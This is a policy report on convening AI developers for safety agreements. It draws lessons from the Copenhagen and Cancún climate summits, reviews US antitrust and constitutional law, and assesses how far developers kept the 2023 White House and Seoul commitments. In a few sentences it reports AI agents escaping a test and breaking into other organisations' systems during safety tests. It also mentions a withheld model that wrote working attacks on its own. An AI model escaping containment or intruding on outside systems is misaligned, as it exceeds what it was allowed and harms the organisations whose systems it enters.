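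A different surprise worked at first the following night. President Obama had failed all day to get a meeting with China's premier, Wen Jiabao. He walked uninvited into a room where Wen was sitting with the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa, and the five struck a deal. Obama announced it to the press before most delegations had read it. At three in the morning, Rasmussen presented the resulting Copenhagen Accord and gave delegations an hour to decide. Tuvalu, Venezuela, Bolivia, Cuba and others objected, and the conference eventually agreed only to "take note" of it. Obama's arrival had moved four leaders who could negotiate on the spot, but the delegates in the main hall were given a finished deal.

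Yvo de Boer, who headed the UN climate secretariat, wrote that the Danish text had destroyed two years of effort. Connie Hedegaard, the minister who chaired the summit until Rasmussen took over, said it takes years to build confidence and hours to destroy it. Both had reason to blame the text, because Hedegaard's ministry and de Boer's secretariat had opposed the strategy.

### Cancún: a late text after a year of talks

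Mexico's foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, chaired the next summit. In *The management of multilateral negotiations*, Monheim (2015) compared the two presidencies using 55 confidential interviews with negotiators, UN officials, organisers and observers. He found that the Mexicans spent the year before the summit consulting widely, including with Venezuela, Bolivia and other countries that had felt ignored at Copenhagen. They also held informal meetings on finance and on how to monitor countries' promises.

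When rumours of a hidden draft spread in the first days at Cancún, Espinosa told delegates daily that "there is no Mexican text", according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November* (2010). She said all parties were welcome at all meetings, and regular open sessions kept delegates and campaigners informed. In the second week, ministers from rich and developing countries worked in pairs on the hardest issues.

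On the last day, Espinosa released a compromise text, and negotiators gave her a standing ovation. Accounts differ on who wrote it. Monheim says the Mexicans refrained from drafting a text. Raman, reporting from Cancún, wrote that the presidency had put the drafts together as "clean texts", without brackets. Both could be right if Mexico assembled wording that the working groups and ministers had already discussed. In that case, Espinosa's denials were fair at the time, because she was not hiding a finished draft.

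Bolivia objected in the early hours of 11 December. Espinosa ruled that consensus "does not mean that one country has the right of veto", and the conference adopted the agreements. Monheim calls this a borderline decision. Bolivia called the result a "hollow and false victory" and said it would go to the International Court of Justice, according to La Prensa San Diego. The complaint had some basis, because the summit still had no agreed rule allowing decisions by vote. But Bolivia won no significant support in the hall, so Espinosa could overrule it without starting a wider revolt.

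### What differed between the two summits

The table draws on Monheim, Meilstrup and the two summary reports.

| | Copenhagen, 2009 | Cancún, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation before the host's text | Mostly private talks with selected leaders | Wide consultation and open meetings |
| How delegates learned of the text | Rumours and a leak | Espinosa released it on the last day |
| Response to the host's text | Most parties insisted on using their own texts | Standing ovation |
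| Final agreement | Several countries objected; conference "took note" | Bolivia objected; conference adopted it |

All of Monheim's interviewees said the Danish process was not transparent, and 97% called it exclusive. For Cancún, 76% called the process transparent and 87% inclusive. These figures probably exaggerate the difference, because people who know how a summit ended may judge its process by the result. *The ‘power of process’ (2016)* argues that countries' power and interests stayed largely constant between the summits, so how the summits were managed explains much of the change.

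The texts partly support this argument. Centre for Science and Environment's *What happened at Cancun* (2010) describes the Cancún draft as very similar to the Copenhagen Accord. If similar terms failed one year and passed the next, the terms alone can't explain the difference. But although Espinosa's text came late, much of its substance was familiar, because delegates had had a year to study the Accord's terms and over 140 countries had endorsed it by then.

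Mexico had other advantages. Many delegates were readier to compromise because they feared that a second failure would push climate talks out of the UN altogether. Expectations were lower, and far fewer heads of government came. The Danish Prime Minister's Office and climate ministry had also quarrelled so openly that other countries asked which of them spoke for Denmark. *Copenhagen and the consequences* adds that the prospects for a binding treaty had worsened in the autumn of 2009, when it became clear that the US Congress would not pass a climate law in time.

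Rich and poor countries were deeply divided over emission cuts and money before the leak, so a research brief by the Fridtjof Nansen Institute goes too far when it calls the root cause of the Copenhagen failure "procedural, not substantive". Procedure may have mattered most on the last night of each summit, when it affected how many countries were willing to join an objection.

### Was the White House Accord a surprise?

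Global Policy's *Book Review* of Monheim's longer study says that good or bad management can decide the outcome of talks where everyone must agree and interests overlap only narrowly. A convener of AI developers doesn't need consensus, so one angry company can't stop the others from signing. But the convener also can't overrule that company the way Espinosa overruled Bolivia. If a surprise backfired in AI talks, the likely signs would be missing signatures and half-hearted compliance.

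The White House Accord of September 2026 went from dinner conversation to signature in five days. It was much less of a surprise to the companies than that speed suggests, because Zuckerberg's draft circulated before the lunch, as Stan reported. People outside the industry had much less chance to react, because Trump posted the text online only late on the day of the signing.

Speed probably helps explain why the Accord is so short. Free Press Journal calls it "thin on details", and companies can agree on general principles in five days more easily than on testing methods. But the signatories had two more months and still agreed on no common technical standard in December. The Dumfries House talks lasted about as long and produced only broad principles. Even with a later deadline, Trump's preference for light regulation, Zuckerberg's interest in rules Meta could easily follow and the disagreements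 among the signatories would have favoured a short text.

Lack of time is a weaker explanation for the missing signatories. If Microsoft and Amazon had only needed more time for legal review, they could have joined by early December, but neither had. A company might see little point in joining after the ceremony, when most of the publicity has passed, but some companies signed the Seoul commitments late, which suggests that missing the ceremony need not keep a willing company out.

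The August 2026 briefing on the review framework came closer to a surprise by officials, since most of the companies there reportedly saw the text only once it was finished. But Trump had already announced in his June order that a framework was coming and when. Published accounts of the White House commitments, the AI summits and the two American texts of 2026 do not describe officials surprising developers with a draft or reward to stop them from organising. The idea that this tactic would work on AI companies therefore rests on analogy, mainly with talks among states.

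The analogy probably understates the risk of making developers feel tricked, because Denmark chaired a single summit, whereas a government may need the same few developers again within months. The Accord's signatories had to decide whom to send to the White House and what dates to accept nine weeks after the lunch. A company that felt tricked in September could have sent a junior lawyer in December and agreed to nothing.

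## What does the law allow a convener and competing developers to do?

American antitrust law gives competing developers considerable freedom to agree on how they test models, but much less to agree on when they release them. A government invitation does not change this unless officials follow a procedure Congress has established. Officials can press companies to sign, but not by threatening to punish them for their opinions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may be able to treat a broken commitment as deception, but it usually can't fine a company for a first offence.

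### Agreeing on tests and agreeing to wait

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which means weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as price fixing and agreements simply to limit output, as illegal "per se", whatever their effects. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could also treat a joint slowdown as illegal per se, in which case a safety argument would probably fail.

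Suppose three developers agree on a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Each still decides when to release its model, so customers lose nothing and may get a safer product. If the three instead agree not to release new models for six months, customers have to wait, and no developer needs to worry that a rival will get ahead.

Dario Amodei's September 2026 proposal falls between these examples. He suggested checkpoints, under which a model with a certain dangerous ability would have to pass safety tests before its developer could continue. This is a testing standard, but it may cause delay. Lawfare treats a similar scheme, in which developers agree to pause together, as a hard case.

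David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks such agreements are lawful. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that preventing a catastrophe increases output, and that the law permits restrictions that a legitimate joint project needs. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thought the developers had hurt their own case by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed common safety protocols and presented later releases as a side effect.

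The Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* makes Lawrence's argument harder to win. Engineers had defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Court rejected the defence. One antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought this ruling arguably prevents courts from accepting less competition in exchange for safety. Lawrence avoids that trade-off by claiming that the agreement helps competition itself, but he would have to persuade a judge that the catastrophe was likely enough to matter.

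Agreements on safety standards carry some legal risk too. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because, after working together on cleaner exhausts, they agreed not to do better than the law required. AI developers could make the same mistake if they agreed not to exceed a common minimum standard. They could also set a test that only the largest companies can afford to pass. The White House Accord of September 2026 creates little risk of either kind for now, because each signatory writes its own standards and none has promised to delay a product.

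### Why an invitation gives no immunity

Competitors may jointly ask a government for new rules, even rules that would hurt their rivals. The Supreme Court established this in 1961, in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were therefore probably protected from antitrust liability when they sent officials joint edits to the review framework, because the officials decided which to accept. The companies would have much less protection if they agreed among themselves to act on the edits whatever the officials decided.

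Informal approval from officials doesn't help much either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus gasoline to support its price argued that the government had known about the scheme. The Supreme Court said that even if federal employees had "winked at" it, the companies would have gained no immunity, because they had not followed the procedure Congress had set for obtaining it.

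A lawsuit is now testing how far these principles reach. Four paying users of AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). They claim that the companies agreed to slow AI development, making subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

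The users will have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Altman and Musk publicly supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, but executives can share an opinion without promising one another anything. In November the judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling does not settle whether the companies agreed to anything.

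### What developers asked for, and what officials answered

Amodei wrote in September that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. But OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Lehane was talking about conversations, while Amodei also wanted companies to coordinate their pace of development, which is legally much riskier.

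The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, answered that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, though he called this a personal opinion. He later said the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning large companies were trying to keep new competitors out. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He thought existing law already allowed for safety work and promised a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

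Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who led the two antitrust agencies under Biden, agreed with Trump's officials that no exemption was needed. David Sacks called the request for one a pretext for building a cartel. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules behind a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026) dismissed the request as a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

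Many lawyers favoured official guidance over an exemption. In 2024 the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had described some kinds of cooperation that the agencies would not normally challenge. They were still working on a replacement in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Most of the experts the Chamber consulted in November opposed an exemption, and several suggested that developers ask for a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it would challenge a particular plan.

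The agencies could also build on their 2014 statement about cybersecurity, which reassured companies that they could share technical information about threats. A similar statement would let OpenAI tell its rivals how its agents had escaped from a test, but it might not cover an agreement on release dates. Guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so even a favourable letter would not have stopped the four subscribers from suing.

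### Agreements under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act provides stronger protection. It lets the president, or an official with delegated authority, sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors and gives the companies a defence against antitrust claims. The table summarises the ordinary procedure in the U.S. Code.

| Stage | What the law requires |
|---|---|
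| Before the talks | The president finds that conditions may directly threaten national defence. A delegated official consults the attorney general and the FTC at least ten days before approaching companies and obtains the attorney general's approval. |
| Rules | The sponsoring official issues public rules for making and carrying out agreements. |
| Talks | The sponsor chairs the meetings, with the Justice Department and the FTC present. The public gets at least seven days' notice, and the sponsor keeps a verbatim transcript. |
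| Approval | The sponsor certifies that the agreement is necessary and sends it to Congress. The attorney general finds that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the purpose. |
| Operation | A federal employee attends the meetings, and the companies keep records for inspection. Officials can end the agreement at any time, and it expires after five years unless they renew it. |

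Outsiders can comment on a proposed agreement, and they can attend the talks unless the sponsor closes a meeting on grounds such as secrecy. The members must be reasonably representative of their industry. These safeguards would have given smaller AI developers much better access than they had to the review framework.

To use the defence, a company that is sued has to prove that it followed the rules and the agreement, and that the government "actively supervised" the arrangement. The defence covers talks as well as the finished agreement, but fails if the company acted in order to violate antitrust law. It probably doesn't cover claims under state consumer protection laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020).

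The original 1950 law gave companies immunity for almost anything the president requested under a voluntary agreement. Congress replaced this immunity with the narrower defence in 1975. Recent administrations have used section 708 mainly to increase supplies. In 2020 the federal emergency agency drafted an agreement on making and distributing medical goods during the pandemic. The Justice Department has since approved agreements on nuclear fuel. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that the section allowed munitions suppliers to "essentially collude" to solve production problems (Breaking Defense, 2026).

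An AI agreement could probably fit the wording of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, because the act defines national defence broadly enough to include preparing for emergencies. Until 2009, the section tied voluntary agreements to preparedness programmes and the expansion of production. Congress removed that language, so a sponsor would no longer have to show that an agreement increased supply. Unlike much of the act, Section 708 also has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

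The attorney general's finding would be a bigger obstacle. Officials could easily justify an agreement to share information about attacks, but developers can probably already share that information lawfully. Developers would need the defence far more for a joint delay, and the attorney general would have to explain why common tests or a government review wouldn't be enough.

The procedure is also slow. The Accord almost certainly did not qualify, because it was signed five days after the state dinner, and even a single meeting requires more public notice than that. The president can skip the advance consultation after an event that damages critical infrastructure. An AI attack on a power grid might meet that condition, but the exception would come too late to help prevent that attack.

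### When a request becomes a threat

The First Amendment's protection of free speech limits how officials can pressure companies. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban books, but it thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers visited distributors to ask what they had done in response. The Supreme Court held that this was censorship because the distributors were not really free to ignore the notices.

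In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court applied the same principle to a financial regulator. The National Rifle Association claimed that Maria Vullo, who supervised insurers in New York, had offered to go easy on unrelated violations by the insurer Lloyd's if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, would be unconstitutional. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not use their power to punish or suppress its views. The Court considered the official's tone and authority, whether she had mentioned bad consequences, and whether the company had understood her words as a threat.

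Both cases would help Anthropic if an official threatened to restrict its models unless Amodei stopped warning about AI. The threat would be unlawful even if the official had good grounds for the restriction, because its aim would be to silence Amodei. The First Amendment restrains only governments, so it does not restrict Huang and the other executives who challenged Amodei's warnings at the White House.

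The two decisions are much less useful to a company that doesn't want to sign. An official who demands an outside audit is trying to change how the company works, not what it says. Demanding that it publish reports on its models' dangers is closer to a constitutional violation, because the company would be speaking under pressure. Neither decision prevents a president from saying he will ask Congress for a law if the talks fail, as Biden could have done in 2023.

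Companies also have few ways to challenge export controls such as those on Anthropic's models, because Congress exempted these controls from the usual court review of agency decisions. A company could still argue that officials imposed the controls to punish its speech, but it would need evidence of that motive.

### When a broken promise counts as deception

The FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the FTC has to show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that customers lost money.

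If one of the Accord's signatories told business customers that it had hired the promised auditor when it had not, the FTC would have a strong deception case. If the signatory quietly missed the December deadline, the FTC would have to show that customers had relied, or were likely to rely, on a promise made at a White House ceremony. A missed board review would be even harder to present as deception, because the signatories promised only to aim for the date.

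Relying on the FTC to enforce voluntary commitments rewards companies for promising little, because a vague commitment is hard to break and a developer that refuses to sign has made no promise the FTC can enforce. A convener who wants enforceable commitments therefore needs specific wording, which gives a company's lawyers more reason to object.

The commission usually responds to a first violation by ordering the company to stop. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ended the commission's practice of going straight to court to recover customers' money, though a slower route remains for dishonest or fraudulent conduct. The commission can generally seek fines only if a company breaks an existing order or certain rules. Facebook, for example, settled charges over its privacy promises without a fine, under an order that became final in 2012. It paid $5 billion in 2019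 for violating that order.

States can act under their own consumer protection laws. Eight of them sued OpenAI in October 2026 over ChatGPT's alleged harm to minors.

### The FTC's inquiry into AI developers

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The Accord had been signed the day before (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). But the commission had opened the investigation in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, so it cannot have begun as a response to broken promises under the Accord.

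The inquiry concerns "unfair or deceptive acts" and possible harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The FTC can pursue a practice as unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. So it could act over the summer's break-ins by AI agents even if the developers had never promised to prevent them.

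On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for information, each more than 50 pages long. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the demands cover safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The request for marketing materials suggests that the commission may compare what the companies told customers with what they did. The commission has not said that it is examining their voluntary commitments.

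On 26 October, the FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). People at other AI companies received similar demands. The inquiry also covers METR, which Anthropic and OpenAI had used to analyse safety incidents. As of 4 November, the FTC had announced no formal action against either company and no date for the testimony. Anthropic told prospective investors that the investigation could be costly and force it to change the design of its models.

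Ferguson also co-chairs a presidential task force that has told all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. A developer that complies may therefore be giving evidence to the head of the agency investigating it.

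## Have developers kept the commitments they signed?

Developers have partly kept their commitments. On average, the companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments have publicly met about half of them. Twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments have published a safety framework, though several have since weakened theirs. It is much harder to tell whether signing changed what the companies did, and there is very little evidence on whether it reduced risk.

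### How the signatories of 2023 scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024, on 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase in the eight commitments. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the phrase described. News reports, leaks and outside analysis did not count.

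Two of the researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, and the whole team discussed the rest. The team traced many of the disagreements to ambiguous wording in the commitments, which suggests that the companies could also have read the same promises differently.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%). Apple came last with four points (13%), though it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

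| Commitment | Average score | What helps to explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Identify AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Many companies passed because they make no such models; the eight that do averaged 84% |
| Publish reports on models | 64% | All sixteen reported what their models can do, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research societal risks | 55% | The wording is so broad that the researchers credited any constructive step |
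| Share information about risks | 53% | All sixteen had joined a forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements with the US government |
| Red-team models | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the list |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company met the item on helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
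| Protect model weights | 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

The paper's summary gives 17% for model weights instead of 23%. The difference seems to come from Palantir, which scores zero in the text but gets full marks in the chart.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guards its model weights well but doesn't describe how gets the same zero as one that leaves them exposed. Companies agreed to publish information about their conduct in only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, and they have good reason not to tell thieves how they protect their weights. The low score on security is therefore weak evidence of poor security. However, at least one company had met each of the three security items, so a company can evidently disclose something about its security without revealing much that would help a thief.

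Wang and colleagues scored generously in other ways. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. They were stricter when a company's claim didn't match the commitment. Meta said it had shared information by publishing material about its models, but they gave no credit because the commitment meant sharing beyond what was already public.

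### First-round and later signatories

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. The first group had slightly more time to publish evidence, but both groups had more than fifteen months, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because the commitments suited its businesses better.

Being a leading developer predicts a company's score better than signing early does. Inflection was among the first seven companies to sign but scored only 37%, below the average of the nine that signed later. It was also the only one of the seven outside the Frontier Model Forum, and the other six averaged 74%. Six of the first seven had published evidence of internal red-teaming, compared with one of the later nine. Several of those nine mainly build products on other companies' models and may have had little to red-team.

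OpenAI's lead may not have lasted. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* has scored six companies every year since 2023 on how much they disclose about their models. Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second place in 2023 to fifth and sixth in 2025, while Anthropic rose from fifth to second. The index covers matters that the White House commitments don't mention, such as training data, so a lower rank does not mean a company broke a promise. But the changes in rank suggest that a score based on evidence from 2024 is a poor guide to what a company discloses now.

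### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul signatories had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish a safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, included frameworks from eleven of the twenty signatories at around that time, and xAI's was still a draft. By March METR had added NVIDIA's, for a total of twelve, and it still counted twelve in December.

Of the other eight, IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones, but neither document was what the commitments required. The remaining six were 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Some accounts therefore count only these six frameworks as missing, while others, including *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), count all eight.

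The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine large developers, found that Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still had not published a framework in June 2026, nearly sixteen months after the deadline. None of the three Chinese signatories had published one by November 2025, and the index's reviewers thought that Chinese developers were leaving safety largely to their government. This does not fully explain the delays, because French, American and Emirati signatories also missed the deadline.

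Mistral responded to the index by saying that its models are open-weight, so the businesses that use them can build in the safety controls they need, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). But the Seoul text makes no exception for open-weight models. Mistral has also signed the EU code of practice, which requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, so regulators may have a document from Mistral that the public has not seen.

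Some reviewers checked more than whether a document existed. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, said in a press release nine days after the deadline that ten of the original sixteen signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six had published no full framework, so the other four must have published something that the group judged incomplete. The group named Meta and xAI among those that fell short. It gave its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic.

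### What the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic had the highest, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The researchers work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

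Scores are low partly because the standard reflects methods that nuclear operators have had decades to develop. But a company that copied the best existing provision on every point would have scored 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest on governance, where such a company would have scored 75%, against a median of 20%. Companies could close much of that gap without new science, for example by appointing an executive responsible for risk or a risk committee of the board.

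Ten of the twelve frameworks scored at least 50% on how the company decides whether to release a model. The frameworks were weaker on what would make the company decide against release. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, because they used words such as "severe" without explaining how to measure severity. Most companies said only that they "may consider" a pause or would pause "as appropriate". No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

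A company with such a framework has met the Seoul deadline, but outsiders will struggle to show that it has broken the framework. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the documents may be more useful to companies internally than to outsiders trying to hold those companies to account.

The evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks comes mainly from the companies themselves. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and Meta had put most of their frameworks into practice by mid-2026, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still working on theirs. Anthropic's rating is based on its own answer to a survey, and the institute generally has to assume that official reports are truthful.

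### Late reports and looser wording

In March 2025, Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document that describes a model's tests and limits. It published one several weeks later. In August, TIME reported that sixty British parliamentarians had accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting the commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had tested the model.

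The Seoul text requires transparency but sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model, so Google could publish late without clearly breaking it. The parliamentarians had a stronger argument about the purpose of reporting, since a report published weeks after release can't help anyone decide whether to use the model on the first day.

xAI's case is clearer. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share the results of its evaluations. Grok 4's hacking abilities also exceeded limits in xAI's draft framework, and the company left those limits out of the final version in August. A draft doesn't bind a company, and xAI may have thought the limits badly chosen. But it published no clear explanation, and the timing invites the suspicion that the company moved the limits because its model had passed them.

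xAI's August version also loosened other promises. In the February draft, xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards, but in the final version it said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted copies of its publications. Google DeepMind made similar changes. Its earlier framework set a threshold at AI that could double the pace of AI progress seen from 2020 to 2024. The later framework replaced that figure with the phrase "substantially accelerating" and replaced three named safety councils with an "appropriate governance function".

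According to the UK and Republic of Korea governments, companies that accepted the Seoul text may change their approach but must explain the changes in public. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for several of the changes by xAI and Google DeepMind, so those companies may have broken their promise to explain changes, even where the changes themselves were allowed. But their internal practice may have stayed the same or improved while the public wording became vaguer.

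### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its previous policy already contained part of this reasoning. That policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival without equivalent safeguards had already created the danger, because Anthropic would then add little to it.

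The argument is serious because a pause by one company does little good if a rival releases a similar model a month later, and the company that paused may lose the money and influence it needs for safety research. But Anthropic knew about its competitors when it made the promise. The pledge was valuable because it would apply even when pausing would harm the company. A pledge to pause only from a comfortable lead is less valuable, since that is when pausing does the least harm.

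It is less clear whether Anthropic also broke the Seoul commitments. Unlike xAI, it explained its change at length, as the commitments require. Signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below their threshold, with no exception for what competitors do. But each company sets its own threshold, so it could define intolerable risk by how much its model adds to the risk from rivals' models. That would comply with the wording but remove most of the protection a reader would expect from it.

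The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause. Its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". Axios pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its seven reviewers share its concerns. That is a good reason for caution about the letter grades, but less reason to doubt the finding on pause pledges, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new policies.

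By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. All of them wanted other leading developers, including Chinese ones, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify, and none offered to stop first.

### Would the companies have acted anyway?

A company can keep a commitment by doing what it would have done anyway. All sixteen signatories of the 2023 list reported what their models can do, and Wang and colleagues point out that the market clearly rewards such reports. Only five reported safety evaluations, which do less to sell a product. This difference suggests that commercial interest explains much of the reporting on capabilities.

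The Seoul frameworks offer better evidence that a promise mattered. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies before the summit, so the commitments can account for at most nine of the twelve frameworks. But the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, led by Bengio, reports that over half of the frameworks came out in 2025, and METR had already counted twelve by March of that year. At least seven companies therefore seem to have published theirs between January and March, around the February deadline.

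That timing is hard to explain without the summit. The EU's AI Act may have encouraged some companies to prepare a framework, but its duties for them began only in August. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign at Seoul and have published no framework, which is also consistent with signing having had an effect. However, companies willing to publish a framework are probably more willing to promise one, and two companies are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

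The same question applies to the White House Accord of September 2026, although its first deadlines fall at the end of December. AP observed that some of its steps were not new to the signatories. The companies' published frameworks don't support AI Central's claim that none of the steps were new. For example, Stelling and colleagues scored OpenAI, Meta and NVIDIA at zero for internal audit, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI at 10% for outside audit. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Google DeepMind and Meta to have their frameworks audited.

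Those companies may have had audits they didn't describe. If they had none, using an outside auditor will be a change for at least two signatories. Anthropic had already committed to outside reviews of its compliance about once a year, so if it hires an auditor in December, that will be much weaker evidence of the Accord's effect than if Meta hires one.

To measure the effect of signing properly, researchers would need to know what each company did beforehand. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, including whether they did anything they would not have done otherwise. Economists can more easily compare voluntary pollution programmes with the threat of a law, because they can measure emissions. A similar study of AI developers would have to separate the effect of the Seoul commitments from that of the approaching AI Act, which affected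 many of the same companies in the same year.

### Did the promises reduce risk?

None of these reviews can show that AI became safer. Wang's team checked whether companies had disclosed certain steps, and Stelling's team checked whether a framework described a process, not whether the process worked. A company could score well for promising an outside audit and then choose an auditor without the skill to find anything. The SaferAI researchers acknowledge that they are assuming better frameworks go with lower risk.

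The events of 2026 give some reason to doubt that assumption. OpenAI and Anthropic had the two highest scores in both studies, yet both disclosed that summer that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The break-ins happened during safety or security tests, so the kind of work the companies had promised in 2023 became a source of danger. But companies that test powerful models extensively have more opportunities to discover such incidents, and a less careful developer might have had the same problem without noticing.

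Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold its Mythos model from the public is perhaps the best candidate for a benefit of the commitments. The Future of Life Institute reports that Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks without human guidance, sometimes for under $50 a run. Developers that signed the Seoul text agreed to hold back such a model when safeguards are not ready. But Anthropic had other strong reasons to withhold it, including its reputation and possible liability for damage, so the decision doesn't show that the commitments worked.

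### Which promises do companies keep?

The 2023 scores don't show that companies kept precise promises more often than vague ones. Companies scored 35% on red-teaming their models and 34% on rewarding people who report flaws, both of which they had promised outright, but 53% on sharing information, which they had promised only to "work toward." The comparison is biased against precise promises, however, because a vague promise is easier to satisfy and the researchers gave companies the benefit of the doubt. The promise to limit access to model weights was also precise, but companies had a reason to say little about it.

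Precise wording probably makes it easier to tell whether a company broke its promise more than it makes the company comply. Nobody seriously disputes that Mistral failed to publish a framework, but people can keep arguing about whether Meta has done enough to protect children.

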